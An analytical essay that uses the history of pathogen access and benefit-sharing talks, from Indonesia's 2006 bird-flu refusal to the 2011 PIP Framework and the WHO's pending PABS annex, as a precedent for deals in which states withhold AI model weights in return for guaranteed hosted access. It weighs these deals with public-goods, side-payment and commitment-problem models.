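# Pathogen access and benefit-sharing negotiations as a precedent for AI benefit bargains

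## What access and benefit-sharing is, and the AI deal compared with it

Access and benefit-sharing is an arrangement in which whoever supplies genetic material or data receives part of what others make from it. The idea comes from conservation law, under which a country might let a foreign drug company collect plants in its forests in return for a royalty or a share of the patent on any resulting medicine. Since the mid-2000s, governments have argued over whether the same arrangement should cover pathogens, so that a country that supplies a dangerous virus can count on receiving some of the resulting vaccines, money or technology. Much of that argument has taken place at the World Health Organization (WHO), and it is still unresolved.

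Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence have a similar form. A state or company refrains from developing or publishing a powerful AI model in return for assured access to AI or a share of the proceeds. Because these deals have little history of their own, the longer history of pathogen deals is useful, mostly for reasons that depend on how a virus is made into a vaccine.

### Why vaccine makers need the virus

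A vaccine prepares the immune system for a particular pathogen, so its designer has to know that pathogen in detail. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke (2021), in *Arguments Against the Inequitable Distribution of Vaccines*, explain that pathogens keep altering their genetic code to get past their hosts' immune systems. Researchers therefore constantly need new samples from different hosts and regions, and they need them quickly.

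The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows how specific the need can be. The virus responsible is Bundibugyo, a relative of the better-known Ebola virus. Doctors have a licensed vaccine against that relative but none against Bundibugyo, and since October 2026 a trial has been testing whether the existing vaccine helps. Volunteers did not receive a vaccine made for Bundibugyo until 30 November, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) by CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development. By then the country had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths.

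The University of Oxford developed the new vaccine with the Serum Institute of India. As in this case, an outbreak often begins in one country while the laboratories and factories that can respond to it are in others. For influenza, Eccleston-Turner and Rourke note that rare strains are most likely to emerge in developing countries, which may also be unable to buy vaccine on the open market once a pandemic starts. The division is not strictly between rich and poor countries, since India makes vaccines. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026) also announced up to $16.5 million for a candidate from Minapharm, an Egyptian company, although Minapharm's Berlin subsidiary designed it. Still, a country can easily supply the virus and then be among the last to receive the vaccine. The legal scholar Strobeyko, in *When science meets sovereignty*,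 gives this as a reason a state may hesitate to share a sample at all.

### One virus, from patient to vaccine

Suppose a farm worker falls ill, and the national laboratory finds a new strain of bird flu in the worker's swab. The state's bargaining position is now as strong as it will ever be, because the sample is still inside its borders. The state can refuse to let the sample leave, or set terms first.

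The tube usually leaves the country, because few countries can do all the necessary tests themselves. Influenza samples go to the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System, a network of public health laboratories that the WHO coordinates. A transfer contract can then impose a second condition by limiting what the receiving laboratory may do with the virus and who it may pass it on to.

A case from 2012 shows what can happen when the state has not set that contract. In June a doctor in Saudi Arabia took a sample from a patient with a severe lung infection and sent it to the Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands, where researchers found a new coronavirus, the cause of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). As Eccleston-Turner and Rourke recount, the Dutch centre applied for a patent that partly covered the virus's genetic sequence, and it supplied the virus to other laboratories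 under a contract that it, rather than the Saudi state, had written. The Saudi government protested that this violated its sovereign rights.

The laboratory reads the genome of the farm worker's virus and stores it as a text file. This is *sequence data*, which treaty negotiators call digital sequence information. Once the laboratory uploads the file to a database, the database's terms of use matter more than any contract about the physical sample. Strobeyko compares the two main choices. The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, which links public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan, lets anyone download anonymously and forbids restrictions on later use. GISAID, a non-profit database that began with influenza in 2008, requires users to register under their own names, credit the laboratory that supplied the data and keep the data off other platforms. It can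 suspend people who break the rules.

On the older route, the influenza network prepares a candidate vaccine virus, a starting strain for production, and then passes it to manufacturers. According to the WHO's *Influenza* page, one of the two main ways benefits flow back is through advance supply agreements, in which a company that receives the material promises supplies for the next pandemic.

On the newer route, the company may be able to work from a genetic sequence without a physical sample. *International Sharing of Human Pathogens to Promote Global Health Security*, a 2021 briefing from the American Society of International Law, describes how laboratories can use a downloaded sequence to rebuild part or all of a pathogen. Chinese scientists submitted the first sequence of the COVID-19 virus to GenBank, the American database in the open collaboration, on 5 January 2020. The success of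 the mRNA vaccines showed how much developers can now do with sequence data. A company that downloads an openly available sequence may never sign an agreement with the country where the patient fell ill.

Finally, a condition can apply to the product. Strobeyko would place most obligations on sequence data at this stage, so that anyone could read a sequence and duties would arise when someone published, patented or sold what came of it. Negotiators have also asked for a share of *real-time production*, meaning output as it leaves the factory during the emergency rather than stock left over later.

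The provider state (the state that supplies the sample or sequence) has the most control at the beginning of the chain, when nobody knows what the virus is worth. By the time there is a vaccine that everyone wants, the state can rely only on a contract, if it has one.

### From free exchange to national sovereignty

For most of the twentieth century, nobody attached conditions to the use of biological material from other countries. Influenza laboratories had been swapping samples informally since the 1950s. Botanists from Europe and North America had for much longer taken plants and animals from poorer countries without asking, and industries in their home countries then patented or sold the results. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke quote the Indian environmentalist Vandana Shiva on the imbalance of treating the South's seeds as free to all and the North's improved varieties as private property.

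The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity legally ended free exchange of genetic resources. Under its central provision, *Article 15. Access to Genetic Resources*, states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, and national governments decide who gets access to genetic resources.

The first is *prior informed consent*. A user, meaning a laboratory or company that wants to work with the material, must first get the agreement of the providing state, which must know what it is agreeing to. A state can waive this requirement. The second is *mutually agreed terms*, which means that the provider and user settle by contract what each will get. The article sets no price or formula. It commits states to share results and benefits "in a fair and equitable way", but what counts as fair is left to the same contract. Under the article, states should also make access easier for environmentally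 sound uses, a duty that has attracted much less attention than the right to refuse.

For some time it was unclear whether these rules applied to viruses, because the drafters wanted to pay countries for conserving nature, and viruses such as bird flu are not something people want to conserve. But the Convention's definition of genetic material covers anything of "plant, animal, microbial or other origin" that contains units of heredity, and in 2006 Indonesia relied on the Convention when it declined to share bird flu samples. The WHO's members later accepted the principle. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke think this was a mistake. They argue that a tool meant for one problem, the destruction of nature, was used to link two others, the supply of samples and the supply of vaccines, and that it solves neither. Whether or not they are right about pathogens, anyone who proposes using the same tool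 in another field should have an answer to their argument.

Sequence data fit badly into this scheme. Strobeyko reads the Convention and its protocol as covering only physical samples, but a growing number of states claim sovereignty over sequences in their own laws.

### Three instruments

Three international instruments now build on the Convention's idea, and all of them will come up repeatedly.

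The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya Protocol on Access to Genetic Resources* (2010) turns the two conditions into more detailed rules for its member states. By 2025, 142 states had joined. The protocol works mostly through separate deals between one provider and one user, and Strobeyko judges that it has brought developing countries too little from the drug industry.

The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework is a non-binding WHO arrangement from 2011 that covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. States share these viruses with the WHO's network, and companies that receive them sign binding contracts with the WHO promising vaccines or other benefits.

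The Pandemic Agreement is a WHO treaty on preventing and fighting pandemics. Its Article 12 creates a Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system, which links the sharing of pathogen samples and sequences to a share of manufacturers' output. The WHO has adopted the text but will open it for signature only after agreeing on an annex with the system's operating rules (WHO, 2025). Negotiators now hope to finish the annex by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

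| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992 | The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises national sovereignty over genetic resources |
| 2006 | Indonesia declines to share H5N1 bird flu samples |
| October 2010 | States adopt the Nagoya Protocol |
| May 2011 | The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopts the PIP Framework |
| October 2014 | The Nagoya Protocol enters into force |
| November 2024 | Parties to the Convention invite companies that profit from sequence data to pay into a new fund |
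| May 2025 | The World Health Assembly adopts the Pandemic Agreement |
| November 2026 | WHO members are still negotiating the PABS annex |

### The AI deal

In an *access-for-restraint deal*, an actor limits its AI development or release in return for access to AI or its proceeds.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer publishes them, the model has *open weights*. Anyone can then download the model, change it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. With *hosted access*, the model stays on the developer's servers and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can monitor their use and cut them off. The two kinds of sequence database differ in a loosely similar way, except that a registered GISAID user gets the data, while a user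 of a hosted model never gets the weights.

In a simple example, a state's national laboratory has trained a frontier model, one close to the best in the world. The state plans to publish the weights, perhaps to help its own industry or to avoid depending on foreign companies. A second state, home to the leading developers, worries that criminals or terrorists would also use the published model, and that nobody could then withdraw it. It offers that, if the first state keeps the weights private, the first state's ministries, hospitals, universities and firms will get guaranteed hosted access, for ten years and at an agreed price, to models stronger than the one it withheld.

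In this bargain, the first state roughly resembles the provider state in the pathogen trade, because it controls something that matters to others and accepts a promise in exchange. The leading developers are like the vaccine makers, because they own the product and would have to deliver it later, possibly when their own government would rather they did not.

In access and benefit-sharing, a provider state receives benefits for handing something over, and the trade breaks down if it withholds a virus. The AI deal differs in an important way because it gives benefits solely for withholding. The treaties on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer are closer to it in this respect, since they offered states something for holding back, and a fair comparison has to include them.

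In the AI deal, a government gives up something it could do today in exchange for access that it will need for years and that a foreign company or government could end. The AI version has no track record, so the best evidence on whether such promises hold comes from cases where states have relied on similar ones. The pathogen negotiations offer more than thirty years of this evidence, counting from the Convention, and share several features that make the AI case hard. The parties are very unequal in technology, and private companies have to carry out promises that governments make. The benefits often do not exist yet when the parties sign, and part of what they trade is information that anyone can copy once it is out.

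None of that makes the precedent encouraging. Proponents may look to it for a model and find a warning instead, depending on how the pathogen record suggests an access-for-restraint deal would turn out.

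## What theory says about paying for access or for restraint

A state that wants payment for sharing a virus, or for keeping an AI model private, can charge only for the difference its decision makes. If someone else will hand over the same virus tomorrow, a vaccine maker has little reason to pay for it today. The state also can't be sure that the payment will arrive. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mostly for pollution and disease, as part of the theory of *public goods*, which are things such as clean air that benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing towards them.

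### How much one refusal matters

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. The supply of a *best-shot* good depends only on the largest contribution, so one contributor is enough, while the supply of a *weakest-link* good depends only on the smallest, so one defector can deprive everyone of it. *Critical Factors for Providing Transnational Public Goods* (Barrett, 2006) gives medical examples. Polio vaccines were a best-shot good, because once researchers in the United States had worked out how to make them, the whole world could use them. Disease eradication is a weakest-link good, because a single country that still has the disease can undo everyone else's work.

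Sharing a virus that is already circulating in many countries is close to a best-shot problem, in which one contributor is enough. Suppose ten states hold the virus and each independently shares it with probability 0.3. If one state refuses, vaccine makers go without only if the other nine also refuse, which has a probability of 0.7^9, or about 4%. This supports the claim, which comes up again in the talks on the PABS annex, that linking access to benefits gives provider states little leverage.

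Restraint on open release is a weakest-link good. Once one developer has published the weights of a powerful model, it no longer matters much that others kept theirs private. Suppose ten actors could release such a model and each independently abstains with probability 0.95. The probability that all ten abstain is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To raise that to 95%, each actor would have to abstain with a probability of about 99.5%.

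The table keeps the same individual probabilities (0.3 for sharing and 0.95 for abstaining) and changes only the number of actors.

| Number of actors | Chance that one refusal blocks access to the virus | Chance that all abstain from release | Abstention needed from each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 24% | 77% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 4% | 60% | 99.5% |
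| 20 | 0.1% | 36% | 99.7% |

A developer with a model to withhold is therefore in a much stronger bargaining position than one of ten states with the same virus. There is a 63% chance (0.95^9) that the other nine developers all hold back, so the tenth developer's choice decides the outcome 63% of the time, compared with 4% for a state with the virus. But all ten developers can make this argument. If universal restraint is worth 100 to the buyer, each can claim that its cooperation is worth 63, and together they can ask for 630.

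The top row of the table covers a virus that exists in only one country. That country's government can block access completely, but usually not for long. In the outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), as Barrett recounts, the Chinese authorities at first kept the disease secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Each country the virus reaches becomes another possible supplier of samples. The first government's power may last longer if its strain differs from those elsewhere in a way that matters for a vaccine. The strength of Indonesia's position when it refused to share bird flu samples in 2006 depends partly on whether its strain differed in this way.

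All these figures assume the actors decide independently, which governments seldom do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ten virus-holding states act as a bloc, all sharing or all refusing, and that otherwise they decide separately. When one refuses, the chance that nobody else shares then rises from 4% to about 23%, and to 100% if they always act as a bloc. Provider states can therefore gain a good deal by negotiating together, even if none has much leverage alone.

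If ten AI developers each abstain from publishing with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them abstain can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how their decisions are linked. It is 95% if they all abstain or all publish together, and 50% if no two would ever publish in the same circumstances. The 0.95 may also change. Barrett describes how an agreement on Atlantic tuna gave outsiders more reason to fish the better it protected the stock. A developer might likewise find publishing more attractive when nobody else does it, since it would have all the users who want an open model. Universal restraint is also harder to sustain over many years. If its chance is 95% in each year, the chance that it lasts ten years is about 60%.

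Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. This is because nobody can leave a weakest-link good to others, whereas each possible supplier of a best-shot good can wait for someone else to act. Harrison and Hirshleifer found the same pattern in experiments (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*). So restraint could be easier to achieve than the table suggests, if every actor prefers to hold back as long as all the others do. In that case, actors mainly need reassurance that the others will hold back too.

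Whether that condition holds depends on the most reluctant actor. Barrett argues that if the last infected country gains from eliminating a disease once everyone else has done so, countries only have to coordinate. If it does not, they are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each does better by defecting although all would be better off cooperating. The last developer able to publish a powerful model could easily have no such incentive to hold back, for example if it has few customers for a hosted service and hopes to win users by giving its model away. Reassurance would not change its mind, but money or access might. This fits with *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020), which finds that identical players can supply such a good without an agreement, but unequal players need one, and it fails unless some of them pay others.

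### What side payments can do

Economists call such compensation a *side payment*. A government can tax everyone in its country to pay for a public good, but no institution can tax states that way, so a treaty has to leave each member better off inside it than outside. Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay show in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics* that states generally miss some of the possible gains from cooperation when they cannot make side payments.

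Barrett argues that inequality between countries can make agreement easier, because those that gain most can afford to compensate the rest. For polio, preliminary economic analysis suggested that rich countries would want to eliminate the disease if every other country did, but that poor countries would not. By 2003, outside donors had contributed about $3 billion, compared with at least $2.35 billion from the countries where polio was still spreading.

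Barrett argues that the payer should offer enough to secure cooperation and no more, since overpaying raises the cost of the deal and makes the payers less willing to fund it. For the developers in the example above, that means paying each of them what restraint costs it rather than the 63 that each could claim. Barrett also thinks payment alone will not always work and may need to be backed by penalties, as in the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

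The payers also have a free-riding problem. Eradicating smallpox took about $100 million in outside help and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, yet countries were reluctant to contribute. The World Health Assembly made only about a third of the money compulsory. The rest was voluntary and came in slowly, even when smallpox survived only in the Horn of Africa. Barrett suspects that governments did not understand how much they stood to gain. If states were slow to pay for benefits this large, a fund to reward AI restraint could not count on voluntary contributions, especially since its benefits would be far harder to measure.

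Offering money also changes how the recipients behave. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, notes that the prospect of side payments can lead countries to bargain harder or to send negotiators who are reluctant to cooperate. With AI, it could also give a state a reason to train a model and threaten to publish it, if the state knows that others pay to keep models unreleased. This tactic is less available to countries that hold virus samples, since governments do not normally create outbreaks to get paid.

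### Whether the promise will be kept

Suppose a state negotiates a deal in which it gives up something worth 30 now, by handing over a sample or not publishing a model, and is promised a benefit worth 100 later. If the benefit arrives with probability p, its expected value is 100 × p, so the state should accept only if p is at least 30%. Economists call the difficulty of making such a promise believable a *commitment problem*.

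The 30% has to hold when the benefit is worth 100, which for a vaccine is during the emergency. A manufacturer might honour nine contracts in ten in normal years but only two in ten during a pandemic. A state that judged the manufacturer by its record in normal years would sign a deal it should have refused.

Emergencies make delivery less likely because the supplier's own citizens want the same doses, and their government can block exports or override a contract. By then the provider state has usually handed over the virus. Barrett gives an example from the United States, where property is strongly protected. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the drug Cipro unless the company cut the price, and Bayer cut it dramatically. A patent is a government's promise to an inventor, with firmer legal backing than most promises between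 states.

Governments sometimes break promises in calmer times too. Britain's electricity regulator fixed price limits in 1994, saw how the stock market reacted, and tightened them within a year. Buyers of hosted AI access at a price fixed for ten years would face the same danger in reverse, because the seller might want to raise the price once they depended on the access.

With no world court able to force delivery, a promise has to be worth keeping. Harstad works out when that is so in a simple model of countries that cooperate repeatedly. Let q be the chance that the others notice a broken promise and stop cooperating, and let δ be the weight a government gives to the next period compared with this one. If each country has agreed to contribute the amount that is best for the group, it keeps its promise only when

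q ≥ 1/δ − 1.

A patient government with δ = 0.9 complies if the chance of retaliation is at least 11%. With δ = 0.6 the chance has to be at least 67%, and below 0.5 no threat of retaliation is enough. A government short of vaccine in a pandemic is likely to care far more about the next few weeks than about future cooperation, and so to behave as if δ were low. The threat may also be hard to believe, because a poor country that stops sharing viruses after a broken promise damages its own chances of getting a vaccine. Barrett points out that a threat works only if the country making it would be better off carrying it out.

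Changes of government add to the risk. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a deal for restraint rather than access, the 2015 agreement in which Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits at first and then began to abandon them.

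Providing the benefit in instalments helps somewhat. Suppose the benefit of 100 consists of ten years of AI access worth 10 a year, and the recipient still gives up 30 at the start. If there is a 20% chance each year that the access ends for good, the recipient can expect about 36, so the deal is still worth taking. At 25% a year, it can expect only about 28, which is less than it gives up. The recipient has an advantage over a state that has given away a virus, because it can still publish its model if the access stops, but that threat weakens every year as the model becomes outdated.

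A state that holds back in AI may also worry about what the leader will do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and tries to convince a rival that it will not exploit that advantage. A rival that does not believe this promise may attack first. In these circumstances, the leader would have to offer more than hosted access, since a good price will not satisfy a rival that fears for its sovereignty.

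### Rewards and sanctions in a model of an AI race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) directly compares rewards with sanctions. In its model, two teams race to dominate a field of AI. In each round a team either follows safety precautions, which costs money and keeps its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed, s. The teams earn a little along the way, and the winner takes a much larger prize. If a team wins by skipping precautions, a disaster wipes out all its gains with probability p. A population of 100 players plays this game, and they tend to copy whoever is doing better.

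In a race between two teams, an unsafe team progresses s times as fast as a safe one but keeps its gains only with probability 1 − p. Two safe teams therefore do better than two unsafe teams when p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety still may not spread, because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe one, while teams of the same kind split it. Across both kinds of opponent, an unsafe team collects three times as much as a safe team, before adjusting for speed and risk, so safe behaviour wins out only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

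With s = 1.5, those two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, taking the risk is better for everyone in the model. Between 33% and 78%, players learn to cut corners, although everyone would do better if nobody did. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that players learn to act safely. Copying the other team's move from the previous round, a familiar remedy, made no difference.

Han and colleagues then let safe players reward safe partners by speeding them up, or punish unsafe ones by slowing them down. Either action slowed the player who took it. Between the two thresholds, punishment generally worked at least as well as rewards, and it could help even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target. Rewards helped against unsafe players only if the recipient gained more speed than the giver lost. When the recipient gained 3 and the giver lost 1.5, the risk above which rewarding players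 could compete with unsafe ones fell from 78% to 44%.

Even so, few players gave rewards, because a safe player did better by accepting them and giving none. The donors to the smallpox campaign had a similar incentive. But when the risk was low, rewards did no harm, whereas strong sanctions held back development that the model counts as beneficial. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is uncertain, and see a stronger case for sanctions once it is clearly high.

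This is some support for paying for restraint, but the model differs from an access-for-restraint deal in important ways. In the model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, while the case for restricting open weights is based largely on harm to others. The reward arrives automatically in the next round, so there is no commitment problem. The reward is also faster development, which a state trying to slow a rival would hardly want to offer. And the players start equal, unlike a leading AI power and a country seeking access from it.

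States also cannot punish one another as easily as the players in the model can. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards matter most when few countries are cooperating and that punishment becomes useful later, but it notes that punishment is very hard to implement in international agreements. Rewards therefore matter more for AI deals than the results of Han and colleagues alone would suggest.

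Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which a state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can last without outside enforcement. When the rewards of being ahead are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Intuitively, a leader has little reason to share discoveries with a rival that is far behind and good reason not to help one that has almost caught up.

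More recent work disagrees about what game the leading states are playing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), two governments would both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing regardless of what the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that states should prefer to hold back as long as their rivals do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leaves the question open and calculates how large the losses from racing must be before a pause is in a state's own interest. The disagreement matters for designing a payment, because states that already want to hold back together need verification more than compensation. If states believe their survival depends on winning, then according to *The Manhattan Trap* no realistic commitment will change their preferences, and an offer of cheap access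 to AI is unlikely to do so either.

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Harstad shows why that can mislead. A negotiator needs a deal that the legislature will ratify, companies lobby over the terms, and the government that signs may lose the next election. A government can sometimes benefit from this by signing a treaty that binds its successor. But in an access-for-restraint deal, the developer that has to keep its model private may not be the party that benefits from the access. A government could gain from the exchange overall and still fail to get the agreement of the company or the scientists who wanted to publish.

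The models also leave out fairness. Barrett cites experiments in which people contribute their share when they expect others to do the same, and otherwise hold back even when doing so leaves them worse off. A country that has supplied samples before and then waited behind other countries for vaccine may react similarly. It might reject an offer with a better than 30% chance of delivery because it finds the terms insulting, and a more generous offer might not change its answer if other countries still came first.

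## Influenza: Indonesia's refusal and the framework of 2011

In 2006 no country had more human infections and deaths from H5N1 bird flu than Indonesia. That May the World Health Assembly called on states to send samples of such viruses to the WHO's laboratories promptly and consistently, but around the end of the year Indonesia stopped sending them. The resulting dispute led to the PIP Framework of 2011. Of all the pathogen cases, this one most supports the idea that a state can gain by withholding access. How strongly it does so depends on how much the refusal contributed to the deal and on what the deal has delivered since.

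### Why Indonesia stopped

According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008), the reported trigger for Indonesia's refusal was a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia had given to the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that applicants had sought patents on modified versions of H5N1 samples from its network without the consent of the countries that had supplied them. Indonesia argued that, across the whole system, developing countries sent in their viruses, companies in rich countries got them for free, and the suppliers could not afford the resulting patented products. Indonesia could not expect better in a pandemic either, since experts were warning that developing countries would get little vaccine unless global production changed a great deal.

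Indonesia based its legal case on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nobody had explicitly applied to a human pathogen in an international forum before. The claim became known as *viral sovereignty*, which *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* defines as the idea that countries have sovereign rights over the viruses within their jurisdiction and can therefore decide who gets them. The claim had a reasonable legal basis. Eccleston-Turner and Rourke point out that the Assembly's resolution disregarded rights that states had held under the Convention since 1992. The resolution relied on the International Health Regulations, the WHO's binding rules on reporting outbreaks, but those rules require states to send information and don't explicitly require samples.

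Critics objected mainly on public health grounds. Laboratories were watching H5N1 for changes that would let it spread easily between people, and a gap in samples from the worst-affected country could delay the warning and the vaccine. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, written during the dispute, calls the refusal potentially dangerous for global public health for this reason. John Lange, a former US ambassador, later made the same point about speed at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Lessons Learned from a Century of Outbreaks* (2019). He also recalled that officials feared a catastrophe if more countries stopped sharing.

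That fear explains much of Indonesia's leverage. H5N1 was also circulating in other countries, so Indonesia alone would have been in a weak bargaining position. But it had won support from other developing countries, including some in the part of Asia where laboratories look for new flu strains. If several of them had refused together, the network would have lost access to many of the viruses it was set up to monitor.

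Indonesia's motives were mixed. *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* treats the demand as an understandable attempt to secure medicines and manufacturing capacity for a vulnerable population, but adds that the health minister championed it partly to be seen at home as standing up to powerful foreigners. Western governments did not want to set a precedent by giving in to what some called "viral blackmail".

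The refusal was never complete. Indonesia wavered, withheld samples for most of 2007 and resumed some sharing in the second week of September. By luck, H5N1 did not start a pandemic in the meantime, so the danger that critics described did not materialise. The refusal was riskier than it looks in hindsight.

### Four years of talks and a pandemic in the middle

Indonesia's first gain came in May 2007, when the Assembly passed a resolution backing the fair sharing of vaccines and other benefits and directing the WHO to convene governments to negotiate how to achieve it. Indonesia and the United States also held their own talks, and the two sides gave different accounts of them.

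The intergovernmental meeting opened in Geneva that November, and by the spring of 2009 delegates had agreed on most of a text. They had accepted that states should share viruses and benefits "on an equal footing", a phrase that still shapes these debates, and had set up a group of independent advisers and an electronic system for tracking samples. According to the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness* (2010), the contract for transferring viruses, the sharing of benefits, and patents remained unresolved. One camp wanted a single binding contract that covered both viruses and benefits, while the other wanted a contract about viruses only, which would have left benefit-sharing voluntary.

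In April 2009 a pandemic began with a different virus, a new H1N1 strain that appeared in North America. Indonesia's samples were not relevant to it. Several rich countries had already signed contracts that gave them early claims on pandemic vaccine. Countries without such contracts had to rely on donations, which the WHO began collecting from governments and manufacturers. It aimed to cover about 10% of the population in 95 developing countries, or roughly 200 million people.

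In October WHO officials said the first donated vaccine could arrive as early as November, Zarocostas (2009) reported in the medical journal *BMJ*. Australia and China had begun vaccinating in late September. By 19 November some 40 countries were running campaigns, and the WHO's *Safety of pandemic vaccines* (2009) estimated from 16 countries' reports that about 65 million people had been vaccinated. No donated doses had arrived by then. In mid-December the WHO named Afghanistan, Azerbaijan and Mongolia as the first recipients, according to *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine* (2009) from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP News. Deliveries started in January, and Afghanistan's 500,000 doses arrived on 22 February.

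The table combines that report with three later counts: CIDRAP News' *WHO: Donated H1N1 vaccine supplied to 56 countries* (2010), the WHO's *H1N1 Pandemic Vaccine Deployment Update* (2010), and the final total from the WHO (2012).

| Date | Doses pledged | Doses under signed agreements | Doses delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2009 | about 180 million | still negotiating | none |
| 18 June 2010 | 200 million | 118.6 million | 37.9 million, to 56 countries |
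| 2 August 2010 | about 200 million | 122.5 million | 60.5 million, to 65 countries |
| October 2010 | | | over 78 million, to 77 countries |

About 39% of the pledged doses eventually arrived. More than half of those came after mid-June 2010, nearly nine months after Australia and China started vaccinating, and the WHO declared the pandemic over on 10 August.

Donors were only partly responsible for the delay. Before it could receive vaccine, a country had to request it, sign an agreement with the WHO and write a deployment plan. Of the 99 countries that had asked for vaccine by August, 82 had a finished plan. The pandemic also turned out milder than governments had feared, so some countries may have wanted the vaccine less by the time it came. Still, the pledges were not binding, yet the WHO's own report to the Assembly in April 2010 listed 200 million doses as donations it had "received".

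In October 2009, before the donated doses had arrived, representatives of 74 states met for two days to continue the virus talks and work on the three open issues. Many now favoured something more predictable than ad hoc donations, though they still disagreed about whether companies should have to contribute. The director-general, Margaret Chan, saw room for a compromise in which every vaccine manufacturer would have to contribute something but could choose what.

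This became the core of the final deal, which went further than the WHO's staff had proposed. Their paper for the October meeting had offered a standard contract for laboratories inside the network and only guiding principles for individual arrangements with vaccine makers. It left out other outside users because the WHO could not hope to reach an arrangement with every laboratory that might ask for a virus. The text that states eventually agreed requires every outside recipient to sign a contract. A working group chaired by the ambassadors of Mexico and Norway finished it in April 2011, after a week of talks that ran through Friday night into Saturday morning, according to ReliefWeb's *Landmark agreement improves global preparedness for influenza pandemics* (2011). The Assembly adopted it on 24 May.

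### How the framework works

The PIP Framework does not bind states. Under the WHO's *Pandemic influenza preparedness Framework for the sharing of influenza viruses* (2011), a state *should* send material from every case of a potentially pandemic flu virus, as far as feasible, to a WHO centre of its choice. By sending it, the state consents in advance to others using the virus on the framework's terms. This advance consent replaces the separate bargain over each sample that the Convention would otherwise call for. The state may also supply a company directly if it gives the same material to the WHO's centres as a priority. *What Are the Options?* (Rizk, Strobeyko and colleagues, 2022) notes that the European Union recognises the framework as a specialised arrangement consistent with the Nagoya Protocol.

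The system uses two standard contracts. The WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA 1)* covers only transfers between WHO-recognised laboratories in the influenza network. Under it, these laboratories should not seek patents on the materials they exchange, which settled part of the patent dispute. SMTA 2 is between the WHO and anyone outside the network who receives the material, from a multinational vaccine company to a university. A recipient can normally pass the virus on only to someone who has also signed a contract with the WHO.

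A recipient's obligations depend on what it makes. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six options from the WHO's model contract.

| Type of benefit | Free of charge | On affordable or fair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic vaccine | Donate at least 10% of real-time production | Reserve at least 10% of real-time production at affordable prices |
| Antiviral drugs | Donate an agreed number of treatment courses | Reserve an agreed number of courses at affordable prices |
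| Technology | Grant royalty-free licences to manufacturers in developing countries, or to the WHO | Grant licences to manufacturers in developing countries at affordable royalties |

The 10% is a starting point, and a company can negotiate anything from 5% to 20%. Makers of diagnostic tests and similar products choose one option from a separate list, which includes training and laboratory support. Universities and other researchers only have to consider contributing.

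The words *real-time production* address the problem of 2009, when the WHO had to wait for governments and companies to decide how many H1N1 vaccine doses they could spare. Suppose a factory makes 5 million doses a week and its owner has promised to donate 10%. The WHO is then due 500,000 doses every week, starting with the first, even while the company's other customers are waiting. Promising a percentage also avoids committing the company to a number of doses it may be unable to produce. The disadvantage is that the WHO receives few doses early on if production starts slowly.

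Companies could choose which benefits to offer. In 14 contracts with manufacturers that Rizk and colleagues discuss, every company promised to donate products or reserve them at affordable prices, and none chose to license its technology. Manufacturers were evidently more willing to give up some of their output than to share the means of making it. An AI developer would probably also rather provide hosted access than hand over its weights.

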